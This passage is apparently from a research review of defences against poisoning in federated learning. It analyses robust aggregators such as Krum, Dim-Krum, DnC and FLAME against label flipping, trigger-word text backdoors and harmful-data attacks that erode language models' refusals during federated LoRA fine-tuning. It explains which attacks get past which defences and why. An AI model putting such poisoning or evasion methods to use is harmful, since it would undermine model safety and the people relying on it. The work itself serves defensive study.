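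The assumption of a fixed $G$ is also doubtful. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that it fails even for fitting a straight line by least squares, where the gap between two clients' gradients can grow without limit as the weights change. They let the variance grow with the honest gradient instead, up to $G^2 + b^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_H\rVert^2$. Under this weaker assumption no algorithm can give a guarantee unless

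$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+b^2}.$$

The familiar limit of one half on the share of malicious clients applies only when $b=0$. At $b^2=3$ the limit is one fifth, which is the share Li and colleagues used in their experiments.

Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a case that avoids the lower bound. If one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, the honest gradients shrink to zero together, and an attacker's update stands out increasingly. Training can then reach the honest optimum. Large networks often have this capacity, and one model can both answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. But the proof also requires $b^2 < n/(60cf)$, where $c$ measures the quality of the rule. With a fifth of clients malicious and $c=1$, honest gradients could typically differ from their average by at most 29% of its length. A short LoRA run on varied chats is also unlikely to end near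 a perfect fit, because the same question has many good answers.

### An attacker who can only change data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues prove in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) that the unavoidable error has the same order when attackers have to train normally, as long as they can train on any data they choose. A trimmed mean combined with momentum (a running average of each client's gradients) achieves that order even against Byzantine clients. The two kinds of attacker do differ in how they affect performance on new data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025), the bound grows with $\sqrt{\kappa}$ for Byzantine clients but with $f/(n-f)$ for poisoned data. With three attackers among 15 clients and the best possible $\kappa$, these terms are 0.58 and 0.25.

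Farhadkhani and colleagues' proof uses two sets of data points, and the distance between them grows as attackers become rarer. A few attackers can therefore do as much harm as the bound allows only if their data can have an arbitrarily large influence on training, which they can't achieve by changing labels.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study this weaker attacker. Malicious clients keep their inputs, change any share of their labels and otherwise follow the training protocol. Let $\xi$ be the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average, and $D$ the largest distance between any malicious client's gradient and that average. Leaving aside the noise from random sampling, the error of plain averaging is

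$$\bar{x}-\bar{x}_H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{malicious}}(x_i-\bar{x}_H),$$

so its length is at most $\frac{f}{n}D$. An attacker who writes its own update can make $D$ as large as it likes, and the bound is then worthless. An attacker who only changes labels can't.

The reason is easiest to see in softmax regression, a classifier with a single layer. For an input $a$, the gradient for class $k$ is

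$$-a\,(\mathbf{1}\{\text{label}=k\}-p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of the class. The bracket always lies between −1 and 1. A false label changes which class gets the 1, but the whole gradient is never longer than twice the input.

A robust rule has an error of at most $\rho\xi$, where $\rho$ depends on the rule. If $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious and $f$ is less than a third of $n$, $\rho$ is at least $f/(n-2f)$. With three attackers among 15 clients, no robust rule can guarantee an error below $0.33\xi$, while averaging has an error of at most $0.2D$. Averaging therefore has the better guarantee whenever $D$ is below about $1.67\xi$.

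Peng and colleagues prove that $D$ and $\xi$ are of the same order in softmax regression when each honest client holds one class that no other honest client holds, provided that all clients' inputs are of similar size. They compare averaging with the trimmed mean and two other rules. Centered clipping limits each update's distance from a reference point, usually the previous round's result, and then averages. FABA repeatedly removes the update farthest from the current average. With $\delta=f/n$, the squared errors have these orders:

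| Rule | Squared error, up to a constant | At $\delta=0.2$, in units of $\xi^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.04 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.11 |
| Centered clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 0.20 |
| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.25 |

They also prove a lower bound of order $\delta^2\min(D^2,\xi^2)$ for any algorithm that treats clients alike. Averaging matches this bound when $D$ is at most of order $\xi$, so it is "order-optimal", meaning that no other such algorithm can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor. This agrees with the earlier bound of $\delta G^2$, because the average squared distance $G^2$ is about $\delta\xi^2$ when a share $\delta$ of clients is unusual and lies at distance $\xi$.

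The experiments used ten clients, one of them malicious. The table shows the accuracy in percent of a small two-layer network on MNIST digits when the malicious client either keeps its labels or changes every label $y$ to $9-y$. LFighter, a defence built for label flipping, clusters the gradients of the output neurons and discards the clusters that look malicious.

| Rule | Diverse, no attack | Diverse, attacked | Very diverse, no attack | Very diverse, attacked |
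|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 94.07 | 83.27 | 94.56 | 85.05 |
| Centered clipping | 92.51 | 83.05 | 91.64 | 82.78 |
| FABA | 94.04 | 94.26 | 86.78 | 77.31 |
| LFighter | 91.70 | 94.49 | 86.81 | 81.62 |
| Trimmed mean | 91.34 | 80.54 | 80.08 | 72.58 |

In the very diverse setting, averaging had the highest accuracy under attack, even though the attack lowered its accuracy by 9.5 points, more than any other rule's. The trimmed mean lost 7.5 points. The robust rules ended up lower because they had already lost accuracy on honest data. In the less diverse setting, FABA and LFighter beat averaging by 11 points. At a level of diversity between these two, LFighter still beat averaging under the full attack, 93.96% to 83.12%.

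### How much carries over to harmful instructions

The harmful-data attack doesn't meet Peng and colleagues' definition of label poisoning because it changes inputs as well as labels. Every token of a response is a label, so replacing a refusal with a compliant answer changes the labels. The model also takes the earlier tokens of the response as input, so the inputs change from the second token on. If the attacker writes new harmful requests, the inputs change from the start. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the result to networks without a server in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, and note that the assumptions about malicious clients fail for data poisoning in general.

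The idea of a bounded update carries over to language models better than the formal assumption does. A language model's output layer is also a softmax, so the error signal for each token is bounded. With LoRA, however, the gradient for matrix $B$ grows with $A$ and the gradient for $A$ grows with $B$, so no single bound holds for all possible weights. In an actual run, a malicious client that follows the protocol still takes a fixed number of small steps. Adam, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, however large the gradient is. So $D$ is probably moderate. Whether it is close to $\xi$ depends on how diverse the honest clients are, and has to be measured.

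The theorems also assume that each client sends one gradient or one momentum vector per round. They don't cover training language models with several local steps on both LoRA matrices, as *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes. Peng and colleagues measured similar values of $D$ and $\xi$ on small image classifiers, but they didn't prove that the two are similar for deep networks.

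A more serious problem is that the theorems' guarantees cover only the honest clients' average loss. That loss was a sensible target in the digit experiments, where the only aim was to classify digits accurately. In instruction tuning, refusals may contribute very little to it. If 2% of the honest clients' training pairs are refusals and all pairs count equally, a rise of 0.5 in the loss on refusals adds only 0.01 to the average. If honest clients have no refusals in their data, a model can minimize their average loss and still comply with every harmful request.

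### From weights to refusals

The bounds in this section limit the length of the error in the weights but not its direction, so even a tight bound is of little use for predicting how refusals will change. Suppose that, for small changes, a model's tendency to refuse depends on movement along one direction in a space of four million adapter weights. A random error has only about 1/2,000 of its length along that direction, since $\sqrt{4{,}000{,}000}=2{,}000$. An error of the same length that points straight along it would affect the tendency to refuse about 2,000 times as much.

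Errors that always point towards compliance accumulate faster over training than random errors of the same size. Over 100 rounds, the random errors add up to about ten times the error from one round, while the errors towards compliance add up to a hundred times.

Refusals also decline abruptly rather than in proportion to how far the weights move. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) moves a model's weights step by step along a chosen direction and scores safety at each point. Along random directions, safety stays nearly level within a region around the original weights, which the paper calls the "safety basin", and falls sharply outside it. A small error that is harmless in the middle of the basin can therefore make a model near the edge unsafe.

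Fine-tuning can quickly weaken a model's refusal behaviour. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which Llama2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost much of theirs within five gradient steps on ordinary instruction data. If the updates had hit safety-related weights only by chance, the decline should have been slow and smooth. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were enough to weaken the internal signals linked to refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including when it was fine-tuned with LoRA. Unlike a federated model, that model had no honest updates to dilute the harmful ones.

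Similar training data can also have different effects. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) pairs the same harmless answers with four rewordings of each request. Before training, the model refused 6% of the mildest rewordings and 88% of the most suspicious-sounding ones. Training on rewordings the model had tended to refuse did more damage to its behaviour on truly harmful requests.

Every guarantee above measures distance from the honest average, but that target may itself be unsafe. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of several safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, chosen so that their gradients conflicted as little as possible with safety. Attack success still rose above 52% in every case.

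## Direct comparisons of image and text tasks

The theorems about robust aggregators don't depend on whether the data are images or text, so only experiments can show whether defences tested on images work worse on text. Zhang and colleagues ran an early test in 2022, when they introduced Dim-Krum. They used small text classifiers, not models that follow instructions, and their attackers planted backdoors that needed a trigger, so their results are only indirect evidence about the harmful-data attack.

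### Existing rules against four text backdoors

Ten clients, one of them malicious, trained a small convolutional network for 30 rounds. There were four datasets: two of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), one of Amazon reviews and one of news articles (AgNews). In the default runs, all clients had similar data. Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times with a different client as the attacker. They tested four attacks:

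- EP changes only the embedding of a rare trigger word such as "cf", that is, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model.
- BadWord also uses a rare word, but the attacker trains the whole model on texts that contain it.
- BadSent uses an ordinary sentence, "I watched this 3d movie".
- HiddenKiller rewrites texts to follow a particular grammatical pattern, so the trigger isn't a fixed word or phrase.

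The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the four datasets. CRFL takes the geometric median, adds random noise and limits the size of the model's weights.

| Rule | EP | BadWord | BadSent | HiddenKiller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 99 | 99 | 100 | 79 | 94 |
| FoolsGold | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| Geometric median | 92 | 96 | 100 | 64 | 88 |
| Median | 81 | 88 | 100 | 60 | 82 |
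| CRFL | 46 | 60 | 86 | 52 | 61 |
| Krum | 11 | 64 | 97 | 42 | 54 |
| Dim-Krum | 13 | 15 | 22 | 23 | 18 |

Krum's average of 54% is a poor summary, because Krum almost completely stopped EP but almost completely failed against BadSent. FoolsGold's failure is unsurprising because there was only one attacker. A rate of 11% or 13% probably means that the backdoor hardly worked, since the classifiers were only about 85% accurate and would have put some texts in the attacker's chosen class even without the backdoor.

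Accuracy was about two points lower with Dim-Krum (84.6%) than with FedAvg (86.7%). Dim-Krum's success varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 points, because it either detected the malicious client or missed it.

### How the image results compare

Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same experiment on images. They cited *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation* (Wan and Chen, 2021) as finding that one attacker among ten clients succeeds less than 75% of the time on image tasks with nearly all typical defences, and even with FedAvg. The exception was FoolsGold, with which the backdoor succeeded 94% of the time on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

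This is a loose comparison. Wan and Chen used different networks and triggers, and their clients had unlike data, while the default text runs had similar clients. A closer match is possible, because Zhang and colleagues also ran their text tasks with unlike clients. Both studies divided the data with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to give clients uneven shares of each class, and both set its parameter to 0.9 (lower values make clients less alike). With one attacker among ten clients, the attack success rates in percent were:

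| Task | FedAvg | Krum |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 57.4 | 9.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet photographs | 57.5 | 0.4 |
| Four text tasks, four attacks | 92.0 | 69.6 |

The gap between images and text is still large, particularly for Krum. The backdoor barely worked on MNIST even without a defence, since about a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class. Krum's result on Tiny-ImageNet is less impressive than it looks because the model's accuracy was only 41%, compared with 63% with FedAvg.

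The advantage of images also depends on the number of attackers. With four attackers among ten clients, the CIFAR-10 backdoor succeeded 99% of the time under Krum and 90% under median aggregation. The corresponding rate for Krum on text, with similar clients, was 96%.

### Relative backdoor strength

Zhang and colleagues explain why text backdoors are harder to detect by considering one coordinate of the update, the change to a single weight. They assume that honest clients' values are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the malicious client's value has the same random variation plus a shift $\Delta$ caused by the backdoor. The ratio $|\Delta|/\sigma$ is the relative backdoor strength.

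A rule based on distance makes an error when the malicious value is closer to $\mu$ than an honest one. If $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the honest and malicious clients' random variations in units of $\sigma$, this happens when

$$\left|\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}+\epsilon_2\right| < |\epsilon_1|.$$

Squaring both sides and factoring the difference gives

$$\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}+\epsilon_2-\epsilon_1\right)\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}+\epsilon_2+\epsilon_1\right)<0,$$

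which holds when exactly one bracket is negative. The brackets are independent, and each has mean $\Delta/\sigma$ and variance 2. The probability of an error is therefore

$$P_{\text{error}} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

| $\lvert\Delta\rvert/\sigma$ | Probability of error |
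|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.03 |

At a strength of 0.5, the rule does little better than chance. In the formula, diversity among honest clients helps the attacker because it raises $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ doubles and the backdoor's shift stays the same, a strength of 3 falls to 1.5 and the error rises from 3% to 25%.

Zhang and colleagues measured lower relative strengths on text than on images. They also divided the malicious client's Krum score by the median client's score. This ratio was far above 1 on images but below 1 on text when they measured distance over all the weights, so the malicious update on text looked more typical than most honest ones.

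The image measurements were averaged over three attacks on one small network trained on MNIST, an unusually easy image task. One of those attacks was label flipping, which isn't a backdoor. The text measurements used the BadWord attack on a different kind of network, so the comparison can't separate the effect of text from the effects of the network and the attack.

### Measuring distance on fewer weights

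An update has many coordinates, and a weak signal in each can add up to a clear one. But coordinates that the backdoor leaves alone add only noise. For a set $A$ of coordinates chosen in advance, let $D$ be the sum of the squared shifts $\Delta_i^2$ over the set. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of error is less than

$$\frac{4}{D^2}\sum_{i\in A}\left(\sigma_i^4+\Delta_i^2\sigma_i^2\right).$$

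Suppose a backdoor shifts 1,000 of a model's million weights, each with a relative strength of 1. If the server measured distance on those 1,000 weights alone, the upper bound on the chance of error would be 0.008. Over the full million, the bound is about 4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. If the weights vary independently, the actual chance of error rises from practically zero on the 1,000 weights to about 31% on the full million.

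The server doesn't know which weights the backdoor has shifted, so Dim-Krum uses the ones that differ most:

1. For each pair of clients, the server finds the 0.1% of weights on which their updates differ most and averages the absolute differences. This average is the distance between the two clients.
2. It adds up each client's distances to its nearest neighbours, as in Krum.
3. It adds 0.9 times the client's score from the previous round, so that evidence builds up over time.
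4. It takes the client with the lowest score and averages the updates in that client's group of nearest neighbours, which has six members when there are ten clients.
5. In every round but the last, it adds random noise to each weight. The standard deviation of the noise is five times the spread among the updates it kept.

The theorem doesn't fully cover this procedure, because Dim-Krum uses the noisy updates to choose the weights. In the example above, the largest 0.1% of differences would nearly all be noise, since a shift of one standard deviation is too small to stand out among a million weights. Dim-Krum works only if the backdoor changes at least some weights a lot.

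The text backdoors apparently did. Against BadSent, with the memory and noise steps in place, the share of weights had a large effect:

| Share of weights used for distance | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9 |
| 10% | 89.1 |
| 1% | 48.1 |
| 0.1% | 22.2 |
| 0.01% | 18.7 |

Dim-Krum's choice of weights wasn't enough by itself. Attack success was 64% without the added noise and 53% without the memory. The results carried over to another small network, the recurrent Bi-GRU, where attack success averaged 23% with Dim-Krum and 62% with Krum. Dim-Krum also resisted attackers who deliberately kept their updates small, with attack success between 13% and 18% in the trigger-word tests.

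It did much worse when honest clients had different data. Attack success rose from 18% to 57%, and accuracy fell to 78%, seven points below FedAvg. Honest clients with different data also send very different updates for some weights, so the largest differences between updates are a less reliable sign of an attacker. Adding attackers did similar damage. When honest clients had similar data, attack success was 24% with two attackers, 36% with three and 54% with four.

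### Fed-FA: estimating differences in the data

In *Fed-FA*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the Dim-Krum paper, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that rules based on distances between weights don't work on text. A trigger word is obvious to anyone who can read the training data, but they say that adding a backdoor to discrete data such as text has less effect on the statistics of the weights than adding one to images.

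Their defence therefore tries to estimate how much the clients' datasets differ, using an f-divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Since the server can't see the data, the method relies on synthetic examples and on the Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Curvature matters because the same change in a weight can reflect a larger difference in data where the loss is steeply curved than where it is nearly flat. A survey, *Federated Large Language Models* (2025), lists the complexity of these calculations as a drawback.

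### Evidence that text is not always harder

A text backdoor can be easy to stop if it changes the weights in an obvious way. In *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, Yoo and Kwak (2022) attacked DistilBERT, a compact pre-trained language model, by changing only the embeddings of rare trigger words. At most one of the 100 clients was malicious in the main tests, and the server drew ten clients per round.

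Norm clipping didn't stop this attack at any limit that preserved accuracy. Taking the median of the clients' updates stopped it, because honest clients almost never train on the rare words. Their updates to those words' embeddings are close to zero, so the median is too. The median became noticeably less effective when 20% of clients were malicious. Multi-Krum also worked when fewer than 10% were malicious, but it reduced accuracy by about seven points.

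Krum's low score against EP fits this, since EP is the same kind of attack. The median's 81% is harder to explain. The attacker took part more often in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but that shouldn't matter much, because the median of nine values near zero and one large value is near zero in every round.

Image backdoors aren't always easy to stop. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for testing attacks and defences under common settings. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of clients malicious and a fixed patch of pixels as the trigger, attack success was 58% with FedAvg, 60% with the median, 83% with the trimmed mean and 5% with Krum. But when attackers used IBA, which trains a second network to generate the trigger, success was 100% with every robust aggregator except one, which reduced it to 61%. IBA's triggers already fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any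 malicious client had trained on them.

Dao and colleagues also attacked two text models, one that predicts the next word in Reddit comments and one that classifies the sentiment of tweets. The backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, but the researchers reported no comparison of defences on text, so the benchmark doesn't settle whether text models are harder to defend than image models.

Pre-training may matter as much as the type of data. *BadPromptFL* (2025) studied image tasks in which clients tune a learned prompt for a pre-trained model that handles images and text. Multi-Krum left the attack's success rate above 80% in most cases. FoolsGold reduced it to 2% in one setting but left it at 78% in another.

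### Backdoors in large language models

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating the comparison on large language models. In *FedGraph*, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA. Up to four of the ten clients were malicious. Each poisoned half its data and multiplied its update by 1.2, so these attackers had slightly more freedom than attackers who can only train on harmful data. The tests included FLAME and the geometric median, but not Krum, the coordinate-wise median or a matching image task.

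With the geometric median, attacks still succeeded 47% to 91% of the time across five kinds of trigger. When the backdoor made Llama give insulting answers, FLAME caught 8% to 31% of malicious updates and wrongly rejected 40% to 61% of honest ones. Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to malicious updates being very similar to each other while honest ones are spread out. Most of these rules assume the reverse.

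One of their tests resembles the harmful-data attack. The malicious clients trained Llama to comply with AdvBench requests that contained a trigger, but the model also learned to comply without it. It answered 40% to 47% of harmful requests without the trigger under FedAvg, and 39% to 50% under FLAME. Under the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, which filters out most malicious updates, it answered at most 1%. The malicious updates therefore probably caused the compliance, and FLAME gave essentially no protection against them.

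The usefulness scores in this study warrant caution. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and random guessing among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would score 32,000. Chen and colleagues report about 256,000 for FedAvg and 353 for their own method. Either training had badly damaged the FedAvg model, which would make it a poor baseline for judging a defence, or something was wrong with the measurement.

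## Experiments with harmful data among chat clients

The attackers in *FedGraph* used a trigger and enlarged their updates. Ye and colleagues tested the plain harmful-data attack, which uses neither technique. They concluded that standard aggregators fail against it, and later papers such as *FedDetox* (2026), which proposes cleaning training data on clients' devices, repeat this as settled. Ye and colleagues' results are less uniform than their conclusion suggests, and so are those of Tao and colleagues, who repeated the experiment on newer models.

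### Six aggregators on Llama2-7B

In each run, the seven honest clients' conversations all came from one dataset, either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The three malicious clients took their harmful pairs from either BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or MaliciousGen, which Ye and colleagues generated with the open model Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Three clients trained in each of 100 rounds, so each client took part in 30 rounds on average. A client trained for ten steps per round on batches of 16 pairs, so it went through its 500 pairs nearly ten times. The LoRA adapter had rank 32.

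The table gives the Rule score followed by the MD-Judge score, both rounded.

| Rule | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | WildChat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | WildChat, MaliciousGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 83 / 66 | 79 / 43 | 83 / 66 | 79 / 43 |
| FedAvg | 50 / 26 | 39 / 12 | 43 / 11 | 31 / 6 |
| Median | 49 / 24 | 41 / 11 | 48 / 14 | 40 / 10 |
| Trimmed mean | 46 / 26 | 41 / 14 | 42 / 10 | 32 / 6 |
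| Krum | 55 / 28 | 40 / 9 | 50 / 17 | 39 / 8 |
| DnC | 56 / 25 | 41 / 7 | 49 / 12 | 46 / 9 |
| FoolsGold | 47 / 25 | 38 / 11 | 42 / 12 | 31 / 6 |

The sixth aggregator, Residual, fits a line through the clients' values for each weight and gives less influence to clients far from the line. It stayed within 2.4 points of FedAvg on both scores in all four settings. FoolsGold and the trimmed mean stayed within four points.

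According to the paper's abstract, existing defences improve safety by at most 4%, but the tables show larger gains on both scores. With WildChat and MaliciousGen, DnC raised the Rule score by 15 points, from 30.6 to 45.6. The largest gain on MD-Judge was 5.4 points, for Krum with LMSYS-Chat and MaliciousGen.

DnC's gain of 15 points on Rule is still modest, since the attack had lowered FedAvg's score by 48 points and DnC recovered only 31% of that loss. On both MD-Judge and the reward model score, it recovered only 9%. More than a third of the answers from the model trained with DnC contained a refusal phrase but were still rated unsafe by MD-Judge, so part of the gain on Rule may be a change in wording. With WildChat and BeaverTails, DnC gained 2.5 points on Rule but lost 5.2 on MD-Judge.

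Ye and colleagues also ran all the aggregators on WildChat without malicious clients. The Rule scores lay between 77.5 and 80.8, so the aggregators didn't reduce safety by themselves. This differs from the digit experiments of Karimireddy and colleagues, in which Krum and the median lost much accuracy on honest data alone. In the chat experiments, the low scores come from malicious updates that got past the aggregators.

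Ye and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't change the aggregation. After the last round, the server trains the model for 500 more steps on 1,000 examples of safe and helpful answers. This brought the MD-Judge score to between 72 and 84 when another language model had written the examples.

### More clients, another model and some code

Four more runs kept the share of malicious clients at 30% but included only Krum and DnC. In the run with code, each honest client held 250 LMSYS-Chat conversations and 250 programming tasks. The table gives Rule scores.

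| Run | No attack | FedAvg | Krum | DnC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clients | 77 | 41 | 45 | 47 |
| 100 clients | 79 | 37 | 45 | 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 90 | 46 | 54 | 51 |
| Chat and code | 60 | 35 | 39 | 39 |

The code run starts from a lower level, probably because half of the honest data contains no refusals to learn from.

Krum and DnC beat FedAvg in each of these runs, as they did in the four main ones. Across all eight settings, the attack lowered FedAvg's Rule score by an average of 39 points. Krum recovered 5.9 of those points (15%) and DnC recovered 6.8 (18%). On MD-Judge, which has no reported score for the Mistral run, Krum recovered about 5% of the loss and DnC about 3%.

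### A repetition on Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B

Tao and colleagues used the same four pairs of datasets and ten clients with 500 examples each, and drew three clients per round for 100 rounds. Their adapter was smaller (rank 8), and their training examples were shorter (up to 256 tokens, half the earlier limit). They replaced Krum with Multi-Krum, left out the median, and added FLAME and LASA. LASA keeps only the largest entries of each update and then filters the updates layer by layer.

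These are the Rule scores for Llama3.1-8B. Three of the ten clients are malicious except where the table says otherwise.

| Rule | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | WildChat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | WildChat, MaliciousGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 91 | 85 | 91 | 82 |
| FedAvg, two malicious | 61 | 53 | 60 | 51 |
| FedAvg | 52 | 49 | 53 | 48 |
| Trimmed mean | 52 | 48 | 52 | 49 |
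| FoolsGold | 53 | 52 | 51 | 47 |
| Multi-Krum | 60 | 46 | 62 | 46 |
| DnC | 60 | 49 | 58 | 43 |
| FLAME | 53 | 43 | 49 | 36 |
| LASA | 62 | 46 | 57 | 45 |

When the honest clients held LMSYS-Chat conversations, Multi-Krum recovered 22% to 23% of the lost Rule score and 5% to 9% of the lost MD-Judge score. When they held WildChat conversations, Multi-Krum did slightly worse than FedAvg, and FLAME did worse by 6 and 12 points.

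These aggregators don't consistently work better on LMSYS-Chat than on WildChat. In the earlier results on Llama2-7B, Krum, DnC and the median all made their largest gains on Rule with WildChat and MaliciousGen. FLAME, DnC and Multi-Krum all had losses with that same pair on Llama3.1-8B.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B, which Tao and colleagues give in an appendix, are quite different:

| Rule | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | WildChat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | WildChat, MaliciousGen |
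|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 98 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| FedAvg, two malicious | 78 | 67 | 69 | 59 |
| FedAvg | 61 | 61 | 59 | 56 |
| Trimmed mean | 60 | 66 | 69 | 56 |
| FoolsGold | 72 | 73 | 56 | 65 |
| Multi-Krum | 73 | 73 | 73 | 72 |
| DnC | 81 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| FLAME | 78 | 75 | 79 | 74 |
| LASA | 68 | 68 | 68 | 56 |

Multi-Krum, DnC and FLAME improved on FedAvg with every pair of datasets, recovering between 32% and 54% of the lost Rule score. This time they also recovered 29% to 58% of the lost MD-Judge score, so the gain isn't just in refusal phrases. But DnC and FLAME made the models somewhat less useful, with MT-1 falling by 0.1 to 0.7 points compared with FedAvg.

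Tao and colleagues conclude that traditional statistical defences fail when clients train small adapters. That conclusion is fair for Llama3.1-8B but too strong for Qwen2.5-7B, where an aggregator recovers half of the loss. This recovery is useful, even though the remaining damage is far too large to accept.

It is unclear why Qwen differs. Without an attack, it reached almost perfect safety scores, while Llama3.1-8B with WildChat reached only about 53 on MD-Judge. If Qwen needed little change to fit the honest clients' data, those clients' updates may have been small and similar, and the malicious updates would have stood out more. That would resemble the perfect-fit case that Karimireddy and colleagues analyse, but nobody has checked whether it happened in the Qwen runs.

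### Three updates per round

In the ten-client experiments, the aggregators received only three updates per round. Malicious clients formed the majority in 18% of rounds and sent exactly one update in another 53%, so they took part in about 71% of rounds. The chance of 100 rounds passing without a malicious majority is about one in 600 million.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, studied this problem in general. They point out that most earlier theory assumes that every client takes part in every round. Suppose $M$ of $N$ clients are malicious, the server draws $n$ per round, and its rule tolerates $f$ malicious updates among them. They prove that the number of malicious updates stays within that limit in all $T$ rounds, with probability at least $p$, if

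$$n \ge \min\left\{N,\ \frac{\ln\left(T/(1-p)\right)}{\mathrm{KL}(f/n,\ M/N)}\right\}.$$

The KL divergence in the denominator measures how far the tolerated share of malicious clients lies above the true share. No rule can tolerate a share of half or more, so with 30% malicious clients, 100 rounds and a desired probability of 99%, the fraction is at least $9.2/0.087 \approx 106$. A large federation would have to draw more than a hundred clients per round, and a federation of ten would have to include all ten.

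The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is too strict for ten clients. Drawing seven per round is enough, because the three malicious clients can't outnumber four honest ones. Drawing three is clearly too few. Ye and colleagues don't say how many clients the server drew in the runs with 50 and 100 clients. If it was again three, malicious clients formed the majority in about 21% of rounds, and the larger federations were no easier to defend.

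The guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues prove for Krum doesn't cover rounds of only three updates. *Fixing by Mixing* gives one that does, for its slightly changed Krum, with coefficient

$$\kappa = 6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right) = 12.$$

This guarantee is too weak to be much use. If the two honest updates are a distance $d$ apart, their variance is $d^2/4$, so the squared error may be as large as $3d^2$. The server's aggregate could then be about $1.7d$ from the honest average, further than the honest updates are from each other.

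FoolsGold is weakest against a single attacker, and it faces exactly one in more than half of the rounds unless the server also compares current clients with the update totals of clients from earlier rounds.

### How much a majority rule could achieve

The draws limit how much any majority-based rule can help. Under a perfect rule, which always removes the smaller group completely, malicious clients would have no influence in 82% of rounds and full control in the other 18%. Their average share of the combined update would therefore fall from 30% under FedAvg to 18%, roughly as if there were two malicious clients instead of three.

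By the same calculation, a rule that picks one of the three updates at random leaves the malicious share at 30%. When Krum scores about the same as FedAvg, it performs as we would expect if it were choosing among the clients at random.

Tao and colleagues' runs with two malicious clients and FedAvg give a rough estimate of the best score a majority rule can reach, though eighteen rounds under full malicious control may do more or less harm than a steady influence of the same average size. On Llama3.1-8B with LMSYS-Chat, the two-attacker runs scored 61 and 60. Multi-Krum scored 60 and 62 against three malicious clients, so it may have come close to that limit. With WildChat, it scored 5 to 7 points below the two-attacker runs. On Qwen2.5-7B, DnC and FLAME matched or beat the two-attacker runs with all four pairs of datasets.

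Much of the remaining damage to Qwen could therefore come from the rounds that malicious clients dominated. A defence that doesn't need an honest majority can avoid this, and the best version of Tao and colleagues' trained detector brought Qwen's Rule score back to 97 or 98 with the same number of draws.

Ye and colleagues varied the number of attackers when fine-tuning Llama2-7B, with WildChat as the honest data and BeaverTails as the harmful data. If three clients are drawn per round, as in their main runs, the share of rounds with a malicious majority rises quickly as attackers are added. The last three columns show Rule scores, and the score without an attack was 79.

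| Malicious clients | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with a malicious majority | FedAvg | Krum | DnC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 30% | 0% | 55 | 48 | 48 |
| 2 of 10 | 53% | 7% | 36 | 53 | 57 |
| 3 of 10 | 71% | 18% | 39 | 40 | 41 |
| 4 of 10 | 83% | 33% | 34 | 37 | 34 |

With two attackers, Krum recovered 39% of the lost score and DnC 48%, the best results for any standard aggregator on Llama2-7B. With three or four attackers, both recovered almost none of it. This is consistent with the most a majority rule could achieve. A perfect one would cut the malicious influence from 20% to 7% with two attackers, but only from 40% to 33% with four.

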